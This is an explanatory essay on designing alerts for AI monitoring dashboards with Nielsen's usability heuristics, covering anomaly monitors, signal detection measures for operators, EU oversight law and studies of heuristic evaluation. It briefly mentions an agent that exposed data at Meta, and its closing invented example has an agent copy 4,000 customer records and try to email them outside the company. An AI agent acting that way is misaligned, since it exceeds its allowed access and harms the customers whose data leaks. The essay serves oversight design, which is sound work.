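# Nielsen's Usability Heuristics and the Design of Alerts in AI Monitoring Dashboards

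## What does an AI monitoring dashboard show, and who has to act on it?

An AI monitoring dashboard is a screen that shows people what deployed AI systems are doing and when something looks wrong. Many of these systems are AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that take a goal in plain words, break it into steps and carry them out with tools such as a web browser, a file store or a payment service. The dashboard relies on an AI monitor, which is software, often itself an AI model, that watches an agent and flags suspicious behaviour. An alert is the message that notifies a person of the flag, and the operator is the person who receives the alert and can act on it.

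Designers often check interfaces against Jakob Nielsen's ten usability heuristics, which are broad rules on matters such as plain wording and keeping users informed. The rules are fairly easy to apply to alerts, but it is much less clear whether an alert that follows them leads an operator to a better decision. Answering that requires knowing what happens between the agent's action and the operator's choice, and how to tell a good choice from a bad one.

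### From an action to a decision

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle customer refunds. One evening it looks up an order, as it does hundreds of times a day, and then opens three payroll files, which it has never done before.

The monitor has to turn this into a number. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that learns from healthy runs alone, so nobody has to collect examples of failure, and then measures how surprising each new piece of behaviour is. It adds the surprises up with CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), an old statistical method for detecting that a process has changed. In the textbook version, a running total S changes at each step by the rule

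S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x − k)

where x is the surprise of the latest step and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Once S exceeds a threshold h, the monitor raises an alarm. Take k = 1 and h = 5, and let the order look-up score 0.5 and the payroll files 3, 3 and 2.5. The total goes 0, 2, 4, 5.5, and the alarm comes at the third file. With h at 6 there would be no alarm yet. Whoever sets the threshold is trading one kind of monitor error against another, since a low threshold flags more harmless behaviour and a high one lets more trouble through. (Precision, the share of alerts that concern real trouble, also depends on how rare trouble is.)

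People don't need to read every alarm. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) reports that monitoring typically stops at detection, and that analysts then spend as much effort on a trivial anomaly as on a critical failure. The paper's remedy was a set of fixed rules that sort findings by severity. The rules sent 243 findings to people and left 10,210 to automated monitoring, which cut the analysts' workload 43-fold. That figure doesn't measure the quality of the decisions on the 243 findings.

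The operator's next screen depends on the product. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity and flags departures from it. Our payroll incident would probably appear as "unfamiliar resource access". Other categories include a spike in sign-ins and failed attempts to reach forbidden resources. The dashboard shows the number of flagged agents at each risk level, and a report lists them. Opening an entry brings up the agent's name, type, risk level and detections, but Microsoft does not list the agent's task among these details. The operator then has four buttons. "Confirm compromise" sets the risk to high, which can trigger a policy that blocks the agent, and "Disable" prevents all its sign-ins. "Confirm safe" clears the risk and teaches the system to avoid flagging similar activity. "Dismiss risk" also closes the case, but the system will keep flagging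 similar activity.

An operator who wants to investigate before acting may have a lot to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) recounts a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. Even with the whole record, the fault can still be hard to find. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* cites earlier work in which attempts to trace a failure afterward identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

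### Alerts after the act and prompts before it

Microsoft describes all its detections for agents as "offline", meaning they come after the activity. An agent could therefore have read payroll files before anyone opens the report. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

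A confirmation prompt comes earlier than an alert. The agent proposes an action and waits for a person to approve or reject it. How much this difference matters depends largely on whether someone can undo the action. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, addresses this in its September 2025 report, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. The report defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the case to a person. The need for it grows with the stakes of the agent's actions, their irreversibility (a bank transfer, a deleted record, a sent email), and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions. Since no single check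 catches everything, the report recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps. It also warns that a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures.

Confirmation prompts can miss problems in a long task because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence does something the user would never have agreed to. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this problem in a model that worked on its own for long stretches. OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the model continue if the monitor was wrong. The message is both an alert about what the agent has already done and a confirmation prompt for everything it would do next.

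There is no settled rule for when monitoring should lead to a warning, a pause, a rollback or a shutdown. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists this as an open research question.

### The engineer on call and the support manager

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the clearest published account of an alert reaching experts, in this case about the company's own research runs. Detectors that use little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word fragment) and pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use more. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing a concern. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they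 can establish conclusively, within another 30 minutes, that the flag is a false alarm. The two steps can therefore take an hour. Still, these operators know the system, are on duty, and have a rule to follow when in doubt.

The refund agent's alert might go to the manager of the support desk, who may well be an expert on refunds but is a non-expert here, meaning someone without training in how the agent or its monitor works. The tools rarely suit such a person. *From Agentic Pilot to Production, Part 4*, a blog post by the analyst firm Real Story Group, judges that the tracing tools the firm evaluated are aimed at developers and serve compliance, finance and operations staff poorly. Permissions are another obstacle, since opening Microsoft's report requires one of several administrator roles.

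Alerts should not all go to engineers, because judging some of them takes domain knowledge. Srikumar and Nguyen imagine a bank whose agents take on new clients. When the monitor flags a possible compliance violation, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes more than skill at sorting alerts. Passi and Singh give a small example of domain knowledge from a biology laboratory where researchers test agents on data about walking flies. The lead researcher checks an analysis by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines do not move in opposition, an earlier step has gone wrong. He can make this check because he knows how flies walk and because the plot shows whether the legs alternate.

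### Four outcomes and two numbers

Any operator's decision about an alert can have four outcomes. The names for these outcomes come from signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for judgements under uncertainty.

| | Operator intervenes | Operator lets the agent carry on |
|---|---|---|
| **Real trouble** | Hit | Miss |
| **Harmless behaviour** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

"Correct rejection" is an awkward name when the message is a confirmation prompt, because the operator rejects the idea that there is trouble by approving the action. Investigating has no separate cell, since scoring is based on the operator's final decision, but a hit is of little use if it comes after the money has gone.

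The monitor and the operator each have hits, misses and false alarms, and the two sets are easy to confuse. If the monitor flags 80% of real problems and the operator acts on 90% of those flags, the operator acts on 72% of all real problems. Better alert design cannot help the operator catch the 20% that the monitor never flagged.

An operator's hit rate is the share of cases of real trouble in which they intervene, and their false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which they intervene. Neither rate is very informative alone, because an operator who stops the agent at every alert has a perfect hit rate without distinguishing real trouble from harmless behaviour. Signal detection theory therefore separates discrimination, how well a person tells the two apart, from bias, how readily they intervene in either case.

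The theory pictures each case as leaving the operator with an impression of how bad things look. Impressions from real trouble form one bell curve and impressions from harmless behaviour form another, lower down and usually overlapping the first. The operator intervenes whenever the impression exceeds some cut-off. Discrimination is then the distance between the centres of the two curves, and bias is the position of the cut-off, as Appalachian State University's *Theory of Signal Detectability* sets out. The formulas are

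d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, that has a proportion p of the area to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.3) is about −0.52. A d' of zero means the operator cannot tell trouble from harmless behaviour, and larger values mean better discrimination. The value of c is negative for an operator who intervenes readily and positive for one who holds back. Both formulas assume bell curves of equal width. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 need a small adjustment first, because their z is infinite. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) is a standard reference for the calculations.

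Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* tutorial works through an observer with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, which gives a sensitivity (d') of 1.81 and a response bias (c) of −0.38. An operator with a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 has the same d' but a c of +0.38. If a redesigned alert moved operators from the second pattern to the first, its makers could truthfully announce that operators now stop 90% of real trouble, up from 70%. But the false-alarm rate would have tripled, and operators would be no better than before at telling trouble from harmless behaviour.

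An organisation may still want such a shift. OpenAI deliberately lowers c with its rule of pausing unless the flag is provably wrong, because it considers a needless pause less harmful than a breach. But brighter colours or a stricter rule can produce the shift, whereas raising d' generally takes better information. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same framework to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs from AI systems.

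### From noticing to acting correctly

Scores like these measure an operator's final result but don't show where things went wrong along the way. For an alert to lead to a good result, the operator has to notice it, understand it, believe it, act, and act correctly. Understanding a warning is called comprehension, and following its advice is called adherence.

Suppose the support manager's original alert carried Microsoft's internal label for the event, "unfamiliarResourceAccess", and a designer rewrote it as "The refund agent opened three payroll files. It has not done this before." The manager would almost certainly understand the new alert better, but the response could still fail at a later step. The manager may assume that somebody in finance asked for the files, and move on. Or the manager may take the alert seriously but have no authority to disable anything. Someone with that authority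 might find that the access was unusual but legitimate, then press "Confirm safe" when "Dismiss risk" was the right choice, which would teach the system not to raise an alert the next time an agent opens payroll files.

Operators can also trust a monitor too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking whether it is wrong or has missed something. An operator who trusts every alert, or who takes the absence of alerts as proof that nothing is wrong, adds nothing to what the monitor already does.

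In a related argument, Passi and Singh say that intervention depends on knowing the system, observing what it is doing and having control over it, but that builders of the agents they studied put most of their effort into intervention and some into control. A confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Their fieldwork doesn't measure how common this imbalance is, but their reasoning is hard to fault, because a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it.

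### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers much of the same ground. It applies to high-risk systems, which include AI used for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI built into certain regulated products. An agent that screens loan applicants would probably fall under it, and our refund agent probably would not. The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the text as amended up to July 2026. Providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

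- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide to disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The listed abilities begin with noticing and understanding, followed by belief and then action. They do not include acting correctly, though under the article, oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

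None of this applies yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law dated 8 July, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for the listed uses apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. According to the latest update of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), most of the standards were still in development in October 2026.

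When the rules take effect, someone will have to judge whether a given dashboard meets them. Article 14 mostly covers what people must be able to do. The EU's data protection supervisor sets a harder test, counting oversight as effective only if it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but would have to watch operators make decisions to find out whether they press it at the right moments. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, see the central difficulty as choosing between simple checklists that may not work and experiments that take a great deal of time and money.

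## What are Nielsen's ten heuristics, and how well do evaluations based on them work?

In a heuristic evaluation, several evaluators inspect an interface against the heuristics and write down the problems they expect it to cause. They don't need test users or a finished product. But some of their predictions will be wrong, and they will miss some real problems.

Most evaluators use the ten rules below. The middle column explains each in plain words, based on Nielsen's *Ten Usability Heuristics* and explanations by Nielsen Norman Group, the consultancy he co-founded. The last column gives the nearest rule in an earlier list, from 1990, because early studies of the method used that list.

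| Heuristic | In plain words | Nearest rule in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Visibility of system status | The system keeps people informed about what is going on, in reasonable time. | Provide feedback |
| 2. Match between system and the real world | The interface uses words and ideas its users already know. | Speak the user's language |
| 3. User control and freedom | People can get out of a state they entered by mistake, and can undo what they did. | Provide clearly marked exits |
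| 4. Consistency and standards | The same word or action means the same thing everywhere. | Be consistent |
| 5. Error prevention | The design stops mistakes before they happen. | Prevent errors |
| 6. Recognition rather than recall | People can see their options and don't have to remember things from another screen. | Minimize user memory load |
| 7. Flexibility and efficiency of use | Experienced users have shortcuts that beginners can ignore. | Provide shortcuts |
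| 8. Aesthetic and minimalist design | Nothing irrelevant competes for attention. | Simple and natural dialogue |
| 9. Help users recognize, diagnose, and recover from errors | Error messages state the problem in plain language and suggest a solution. | Good error messages |
| 10. Help and documentation | Any instructions are easy to search and list concrete steps. | None |

Nielsen's heuristics are so broad that one fault can break several. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing* (Lauesen and Musgrove, 2005) describes a user of an old version of Microsoft Word who asks for a gap of "0.5 lines" after some text. Word rejects this because it requires "0.5 li", and the error message doesn't explain what to type. The heuristics on familiar language, memory, error messages and error prevention all apply. But Lauesen's preferred fix, showing examples of valid entries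 in the message, comes from an extra rule of his own.

### From a grading scheme to ten rules

In *How I Developed the 10 Usability Heuristics*, Nielsen (2024) recalls that he and Rolf Molich drew up the first version of the list in 1989 to grade student exercises at the Technical University of Denmark, and he admits that it was a matter of opinion. Nielsen and Molich (1990) listed nine heuristics in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*. They point out that guideline collections of the time had about a thousand rules, which developers found intimidating.

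Nielsen later tried to give the list a stronger empirical basis. In *Enhancing the Explanatory Power of Usability Heuristics* (1994), he took 249 usability problems from 11 earlier projects and 101 principles from seven published sets, including his own. He scored how well each principle explained each problem, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (completely). He assigned all 25,149 scores himself because a rater needed to have worked on the original projects. He warned readers not to rely on fine distinctions in the data.

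Nielsen then ran a principal components analysis, a statistical method that groups principles whose scores rise and fall together into factors. The largest factor accounted for 6.1% of the variation in the scores, and the top seven together accounted for only 30%. Reaching 90% took 53 factors, far too many for an evaluator to keep in mind. This suggests that usability problems don't have just a few underlying causes.

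Those top seven factors became rules 1 to 7, and Nielsen named them. He also explained how the more similar ones differ. "Visibility of system status" is mostly about what the system is doing now, while "recognition rather than recall" is about what the user could do next. "User control" is about escaping from a state, and "flexibility" is about optional ways around the usual steps.

Nielsen then asked the easier question of how many problems had at least one principle that explained a major part of them (a score of 3 or more). He started with the principle that explained the most problems, then repeatedly added the one that explained the most remaining problems. This produced a set of ten that covered 85% of all the problems. A second set of ten covered 95% of the 82 serious ones. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the principles work, since Nielsen picked them using the same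 problems. From the two sets, he identified two themes that the seven factors lacked, clean design and help with errors, and adding these brought the list to nine.

The tenth rule, help and documentation, was not a product of this analysis but was already in a revised version of the old list, where its average score of 0.23 out of 5 was the lowest of the ten. *Heuristic Evaluation*, a set of course slides by Müller-Birn (2023), attributes the full list of ten to a book chapter that Nielsen also published in 1994. Nielsen's 2024 account leaves out this step and describes the ten rules as ten factors. The 1994 paper does mention a top ten of factors, but two of them, on well-structured features and default values, never became rules.

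Nielsen's heuristics summarise problems that people had already found in text screens, early graphical programs and telephone menus. But the main goal of heuristic evaluation is to find new problems, and Nielsen wrote that it "remains to be seen" how well the heuristics work for that.

### The inspection, step by step

Each evaluator first works alone, listing the design's problems and the heuristic that each one breaks. In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) used a telephone banking service in which a caller wants to move $1,000 from savings to checking. The system asks for both accounts and for the amount in cents, reads the transfer back and asks the caller to confirm it. After the caller confirms, the system tells them that they do not have access to "this function". An evaluator reading a transcript of the call might list separately that the message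 comes too late, doesn't specify the function and offers no way to fix the problem.

The next step is to merge the evaluators' reports into one list. Nielsen and Molich recommended keeping evaluators apart until then, because people who work together may all approach the interface in the same way and miss the same things. Some teams instead find the problems together and rate them separately. Merging is slow. Musgrove had to reduce about 600 reports on a hotel website to 145 distinct problems, and it was often unclear whether two teams were describing the same fault.

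Evaluators then rate how severe each problem is. Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025), in *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, reproduce the usual scale:

- 0: not a usability problem at all
- 1: cosmetic, worth fixing only if there is time to spare
- 2: minor, low priority
- 3: major, high priority
- 4: a catastrophe that the team must fix before release

Princeton University's *Heuristic Evaluation Handout* tells evaluators to consider how often a problem occurs, how hard it is to overcome, and whether it keeps bothering people after they know about it.

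These ratings are a weak basis for deciding what to fix first. Bailey (2005) reviews the research in *Judging the Severity of Usability Issues on Web Sites*. In one study from 1998, five professionals rated the problems they expected, and 30 people then used the system. The correlation between a problem's average rating and the number of people who ran into it was −0.12, which is close to zero. In another study, four specialists watched the same recordings of people using a system and ranked the problems they saw. No problem appeared in all four top-ten lists. Bailey advises fixing most or all of the problems on the list, which only works if most of them are real.

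### What one evaluator finds, and what five find

Nielsen and Molich ran four experiments to see how many problems a single evaluator would find. None of the evaluators was a usability expert, although the students among them had heard a lecture on the rules.

| Interface | Evaluators | What they inspected | Known problems | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teledata, a Danish information service | 37 computer science students | Ten printed screens | 52 | 51% |
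| Mantel, an invented service that looks up telephone numbers | 77 readers of a computer magazine | A one-page description | 30 | 38% |
| Savings, a bank's telephone service | 34 computer science students | The live system | 48 | 26% |
| Transport, a telephone service for bus routes | The same 34 students | The live system | 34 | 20% |

The telephone services may have been harder to inspect because a spoken message is gone before anyone can study it. A dashboard notification that disappears after a few seconds could be hard to inspect for the same reason.

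An organisation can't solve this by relying on its best evaluator. Among the 34 students who inspected both telephone services, scores on one predicted only a third of the variation in scores on the other (R² = 0.33). Weak evaluators also found some of the hard problems that strong ones missed. *How to Conduct a Heuristic Evaluation* therefore recommends using several evaluators. Nielsen and Molich combined the reports of randomly chosen students and readers and found that groups of five identified about two thirds of the known problems on average. They recommended using three to five evaluators and spending any remaining money on other methods.

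Simple probability shows why groups do so much better. Suppose each evaluator has a probability p of finding any given problem. One evaluator misses it with probability 1 − p, and n evaluators working independently all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected share that at least one of them finds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each evaluator has a 20% chance of finding a given problem (p = 0.2), five evaluators (n = 5) would be expected to find 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of the problems. Ten evaluators would be expected to find 89%, because each additional person adds less than the one before.

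The formula assumes that evaluators don't influence one another, that whoever merges the reports recognises every problem, and that all problems are equally easy to find. The last assumption is clearly wrong. Suppose half the problems are easy (p = 0.35) and half are hard (p = 0.05), so the average is still 0.2. Five evaluators would then find 88% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, or about 56% overall. In the bus-route experiment, where the average was 20%, Nielsen and Molich's groups of five found a little over half.

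Nielsen's 1992 banking study provides data for checking the formula at different skill levels. He gave the transcript to 31 students with no usability training, 19 usability specialists, and 14 "double specialists" who also knew telephone interfaces. The group results are his, and the formula column applies the equation above to his averages.

| Evaluators | One person finds | Group size | Formula | Nielsen's groups |
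|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22% | 5 | 71% | 51% |
| Usability specialists | 41% | 5 | 93% | 87% |
| Double specialists | 60% | 3 | 94% | 90% |

The formula is too optimistic in every case, especially for the students. More than half of them noticed each of the three worst faults, but hardly any noticed most of the others, and adding more students who miss the same faults doesn't help much. One of these missed faults matters for alerts. Only 6% of students and 21% of double specialists noticed that the error message should have told the caller what to do next.

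The double specialists' advantage came mainly from their knowledge of telephones. They did much better than ordinary specialists on five problems in particular, all of which had to do with using a telephone or with hearing information instead of seeing it. One was a menu that reads out the number to press before saying what it is for. By analogy, someone who has worked with AI monitors would probably spot faults in a dashboard that a general usability specialist would miss, though we can't tell from Nielsen's study how many.

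### The rules that are hardest to apply

Nielsen also pooled 211 problems from six interfaces to see whether some rules were harder to apply than others. Groups of three evaluators found only 40% of the problems under "provide clearly marked exits", 54% of those under "prevent errors" and 56% of those under "good error messages", compared with 58% to 77% for the other six rules. The exact percentage for exits is unreliable because it is based on nine problems, but the difference between these three rules and the other six was too large to attribute to chance.

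This is a problem for anyone inspecting an AI dashboard, because the three rules cover whether an operator can stop an agent, reverse a mistaken click, or avoid pressing the wrong button. Nielsen suggested supplementing the inspection by watching for when real users get stuck.

He found a related weakness when evaluators worked from paper. Groups of three found 77% of the problems in a single visible element, but 58% of those where an element was missing. This gap did not appear with a running system, probably because evaluators get stuck when they need the missing element, whereas on paper they turn to the next page. A team that inspects only screenshots of an agent report could easily fail to notice that the report omits the agent's task.

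### How many predicted problems are real?

All these percentages compare the problems evaluators found with lists that other evaluators, or Nielsen and Molich, had compiled. Nobody had checked the lists by watching users. Nielsen and Molich defended theirs partly by saying that most of the problems were obvious once someone pointed them out. They also wrote that evaluators rarely reported anything the two of them wouldn't call a problem.

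Gilbert Cockton and Alan Woolrych applied a stricter test. Cockton and Woolrych (2002), in *Sale Must End*, measure an inspection in two ways:

thoroughness = real problems predicted ÷ all real problems

validity = real problems predicted ÷ all problems predicted

A problem is "real" here if it turned up when people used the product. If an interface has 20 real problems and an inspection predicts 30, of which 12 are real, its thoroughness is 12/20, or 60%, and its validity is 12/30, or 40%. Thoroughness corresponds to a monitor's hit rate and validity to its precision. Multiplying the two gives a single effectiveness score, here 0.24.

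*Understanding inspection methods* (Cockton and Woolrych, 2001) reports their main study. Ninety-nine analysts, working in groups, inspected the drawing tools of an office program, and the researchers then ran user tests. Of all the predictions, 65% were false positives, meaning problems that users never met, so validity was 35%.

Woolrych, Cockton and Hindmarch (2004), in *Falsification testing for usability inspection method assessment*, designed their tests to avoid dismissing a real problem just because no test user happened to run into it. For each prediction, they worked out what a user would have to do to encounter the problem, then wrote tasks that required it. For example, some analysts had predicted that people would struggle to tell the small toolbar buttons apart, so the test had people change the colour of objects and the size of text. If people complete such tasks without difficulty,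 there is good reason to call the prediction false.

Cockton and Woolrych give a misleading status bar message as an example of how a sensible prediction can fail. The message breaks the rules, but it does no harm if users never read the status bar.

Nielsen had argued in 1992 that ordinary user tests can miss real problems. Information that appears in a different place on each screen, for example, might slow people down by less than a second, which a test wouldn't pick up. Across thousands of uses by telephone operators, those delays could still cost a company a lot of money. He is right about that kind of cost, so some of the 65% may have been real but tiny problems. An alert, however, should be judged by whether it helps the operator make a better decision, and a half-second delay in reading will rarely change that.

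The analysts also often cited the wrong heuristic. Their training materials included questions for checking whether a heuristic applied to a problem, and 69% of their predictions cited one that failed this check. The predictions that were both correct and matched to an appropriate heuristic tended to concern minor or infrequent problems. Cockton and Woolrych suspect that analysts found the serious problems through common sense and attached a heuristic afterward. A redesign could then suffer, because a team with the wrong explanation for a problem may choose the wrong fix.

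Knowledge of the users, their tasks and the application helped analysts reject false predictions. The heuristics themselves were of little help. This fits Nielsen's results for double specialists and suggests that whoever inspects an alert should know what the operator knows and what else the operator has to do that day.

Adding evaluators increases false positives, because a problem goes on the merged list even if only one person reports it. In Cockton and Woolrych's data, thoroughness rose and then levelled off as analysts were added, while validity fell. Effectiveness peaked at seven analysts and slipped after eight. Dropping the predictions made by only one analyst would not have helped in their main study. Nine of these thirteen predictions were false, but removing all thirteen would have lowered both thoroughness and validity. It is safer for the analysts to meet and agree on a list,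 but that takes up much of the time the method is supposed to save.

Making the changes that heuristic evaluation suggests may not improve users' performance. *A Comparison of User Testing and Heuristic Evaluation Methods* (Maguire and Isherwood, 2019) describes a 1992 experiment by R. W. Bailey and two colleagues in which people used two text screens to answer questions about telephone bills. Heuristic evaluation suggested up to 43 changes, but repeated user testing showed that only two of them improved performance. The experiment used a single small task on an outdated interface, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. Still, it measured how well people performed after a change, which counts of usability problems can't show. A product team may care more about that than about whether a problem is real.

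### Inspection against user testing

The natural alternative to inspection is user testing, in which people from the intended audience attempt real tasks while someone watches. In Maguire and Isherwood's study, 16 people with a background in usability inspected two commercial websites, and 16 ordinary computer users did tasks on the same sites. Inspection revealed 166 distinct problems and testing revealed 36, but only 9% of the total turned up in both.

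That overlap is about 17 problems. The inspectors found about half of the problems that users had, but only about a tenth of their own list came up in the user tests. The other problems they listed may still be real, because the inspectors could explore the sites freely, while the users had to stick to set tasks and never saw many of the pages. The problems from user testing were slightly more severe on average, at 2.02 against 1.71 on the scale of 0 to 4.

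Inspection did better in other comparisons. In *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World*, Jeffries, Miller and colleagues had four groups evaluate an unreleased software product, each with a different technique. Heuristic evaluation by several specialists found the most serious problems for the least effort. According to Maguire and Isherwood, however, user testing in the same study found additional problems that tended to be more important. They also cite a study of four dental records systems in which inspection identified an average of 50% of the problems that users had.

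The best result for inspection comes from a 2003 study in which Rolf Molich and Robin Jeffries had 17 leading usability teams evaluate the booking website of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York. Eight teams inspected the site and nine tested it with users. Together they reported the 145 problems on Musgrove's merged list. Both kinds of team found 72 of these, the testing teams alone found another 39, and the inspection teams alone found the other 34. With the user tests as the standard, the inspections had a thoroughness of 65% and a validity of 68%, nearly twice the validity in the 99-analyst study.

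Lauesen and Musgrove then asked whether the two kinds of team differed by more than luck would explain. If both methods are equally likely to find a given problem, then the teams that report it are in effect a random draw from the 17. Take a problem that five teams reported. The chance that exactly four of them were testing teams is

C(9,4) × C(8,1) ÷ C(17,5) = 126 × 8 ÷ 6,188 = 16.3%

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b teams from a. A split of four to one is therefore quite ordinary. Repeating this for every problem, Lauesen and Musgrove found five that leaned unusually far toward the testing teams, where chance would produce about two. Two leaned unusually far toward inspection, where chance would produce about three. They concluded that there was no significant difference between the methods overall, although they allowed that testing might be slightly better.

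The experiment also raises doubts about using user tests as a standard. Of the 39 problems that only testing teams found, 24 were each found by only one team. Across methods, over a third of the 145 problems were each found by only one team. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* puts agreement between evaluators at anywhere from 5% to 65% across several methods. Some apparent false positives in one study might therefore be real problems that other testers would have found.

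Lauesen and Musgrove limit their conclusion to conditions like those of the contest. The site had been live for about a year, so most of its obvious faults were probably gone. The inspectors could use it as a customer would, and both groups included top professionals who thought up unusual bookings to try. When evaluators look at mock-ups one screen at a time early in a project, Lauesen and Musgrove expect them to find about half of the real problems and expect half of their reports to be false.

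That early situation is probably closer to how most teams would check an alert. An alert is hard to try out because the evaluator needs a misbehaving agent, a monitor that has flagged it, and some reason to be unsure whether the flag is right. An evaluator looking at a picture of the alert already knows to judge it, whereas an operator might see it between two other tasks. Letting evaluators handle staged incidents on a working dashboard would bring them closer to the conditions in which the expert teams did well.

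### AI models as evaluators

Language models that can read images could make inspection much cheaper, but two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how well they find usability issues. In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?*, Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o screenshots of a public website with maps and data on mining. It found only 14 of the 66 issues (21.2%) that three human experts had reported. Zhong and colleagues tested OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 on two apps, where it identified 73% and 77% of the usability issues, compared with 57% and 63% for five experienced evaluators together.

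Much of the disagreement comes from how each team calculated scores. Guerino and colleagues used the experts' own list of issues as the standard, so the experts would have scored 100% by definition. GPT-4o found 27 issues that the experts had missed, but these didn't raise its score. Zhong and colleagues must have used a longer list than their five human evaluators produced, since the five together found fewer than two thirds of the issues on it. With such a list, a model gets credit for real issues that the human evaluators missed.

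The studies also prompted the models differently. Guerino and colleagues showed GPT-4o 20 screenshots, one at a time, and ran the prompt once on each. Zhong and colleagues told GPT-4 what the user was trying to do and gave it the screens in the order they appear. They revised their instructions several times, after an early version led the model to praise the design instead of criticising it. The prompts they describe asked for at least two problems per heuristic, which would tend to produce a long list.

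A long list of reported problems can contain many mistakes. Guerino and colleagues rejected 24.3% of GPT-4o's reports, some because they described interactions that nobody could judge from a still image. This figure isn't comparable with Cockton and Woolrych's 65%, because researchers decided which of GPT-4o's reports to reject, while the 65% came from user tests.

GPT-4's performance held steady from task to task, while the human evaluators' declined. It was also better than they were at spotting inconsistent layouts, and its results were stable across two accounts and three months. Zhong and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4 did best of the three.

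The weaknesses matter more for alerts. GPT-4 had trouble with faults that involve more than one screen. GPT-4o did relatively well on clean design and familiar wording but poorly on flexibility, control and efficiency. Human evaluators in 1992 also struggled with exits, which are now part of the rule on control. On a dashboard, an evaluator has to follow a case from the alert to the report, then to the button and what happens after someone presses it, which a screenshot of the button can't show.

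These models are all well behind those available in late 2026, so the scores probably understate what an AI evaluator can do now. A current agent could click through a live dashboard instead of reading still images, which would remove one of the main handicaps in Guerino and colleagues' study. Its reports would still be predictions about people. To find out how many are true, evaluators would need to do what Woolrych and colleagues did, which was to give users tasks that ought to expose each problem and see whether they have trouble.

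## What do the ten heuristics reveal about an alert from an AI monitor?

The following example is invented. A company uses an AI agent to answer customers' questions. One afternoon the agent reads 4,000 customer records, copies them into a file and tries to email the file to an address outside the company. An AI monitor puts the email on hold and alerts the manager of the support desk, who is a non-expert. The whole alert consists of one line and two buttons:

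> Anomaly 0.87, policy data_exfil_v2
>
> Buttons: Dismiss / Terminate

"Exfil" is short for exfiltration, security engineers' term for taking data out of a system without permission. The message is both an alert about the records the agent has read and a confirmation prompt for the email it wants to send. "Dismiss" lets the agent send the email, and "Terminate" shuts down the agent, which is in the middle of chats with 12 other customers. Neither the manager nor an evaluator with a screenshot could work this out, so whoever inspects the alert has to press the buttons in a test or ask the developers.

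### Ten faults and their repairs

The severity ratings here use the usual scale from 0 (not a problem) to 4 (a catastrophe). Another evaluator could reasonably disagree with several of the ratings.

The alert breaks rule 1, visibility of system status, because it doesn't make clear whether the email has been sent. This is a catastrophe (4). A manager who assumes the data has already left may see nothing to stop and press "Dismiss" to clear the screen, which sends the file. The alert should say, "The agent has not sent the email. It will stay on hold until someone decides." The company must then make sure the email stays on hold even if nobody answers. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends denying an action by default when the people supervising the agent are unreachable.

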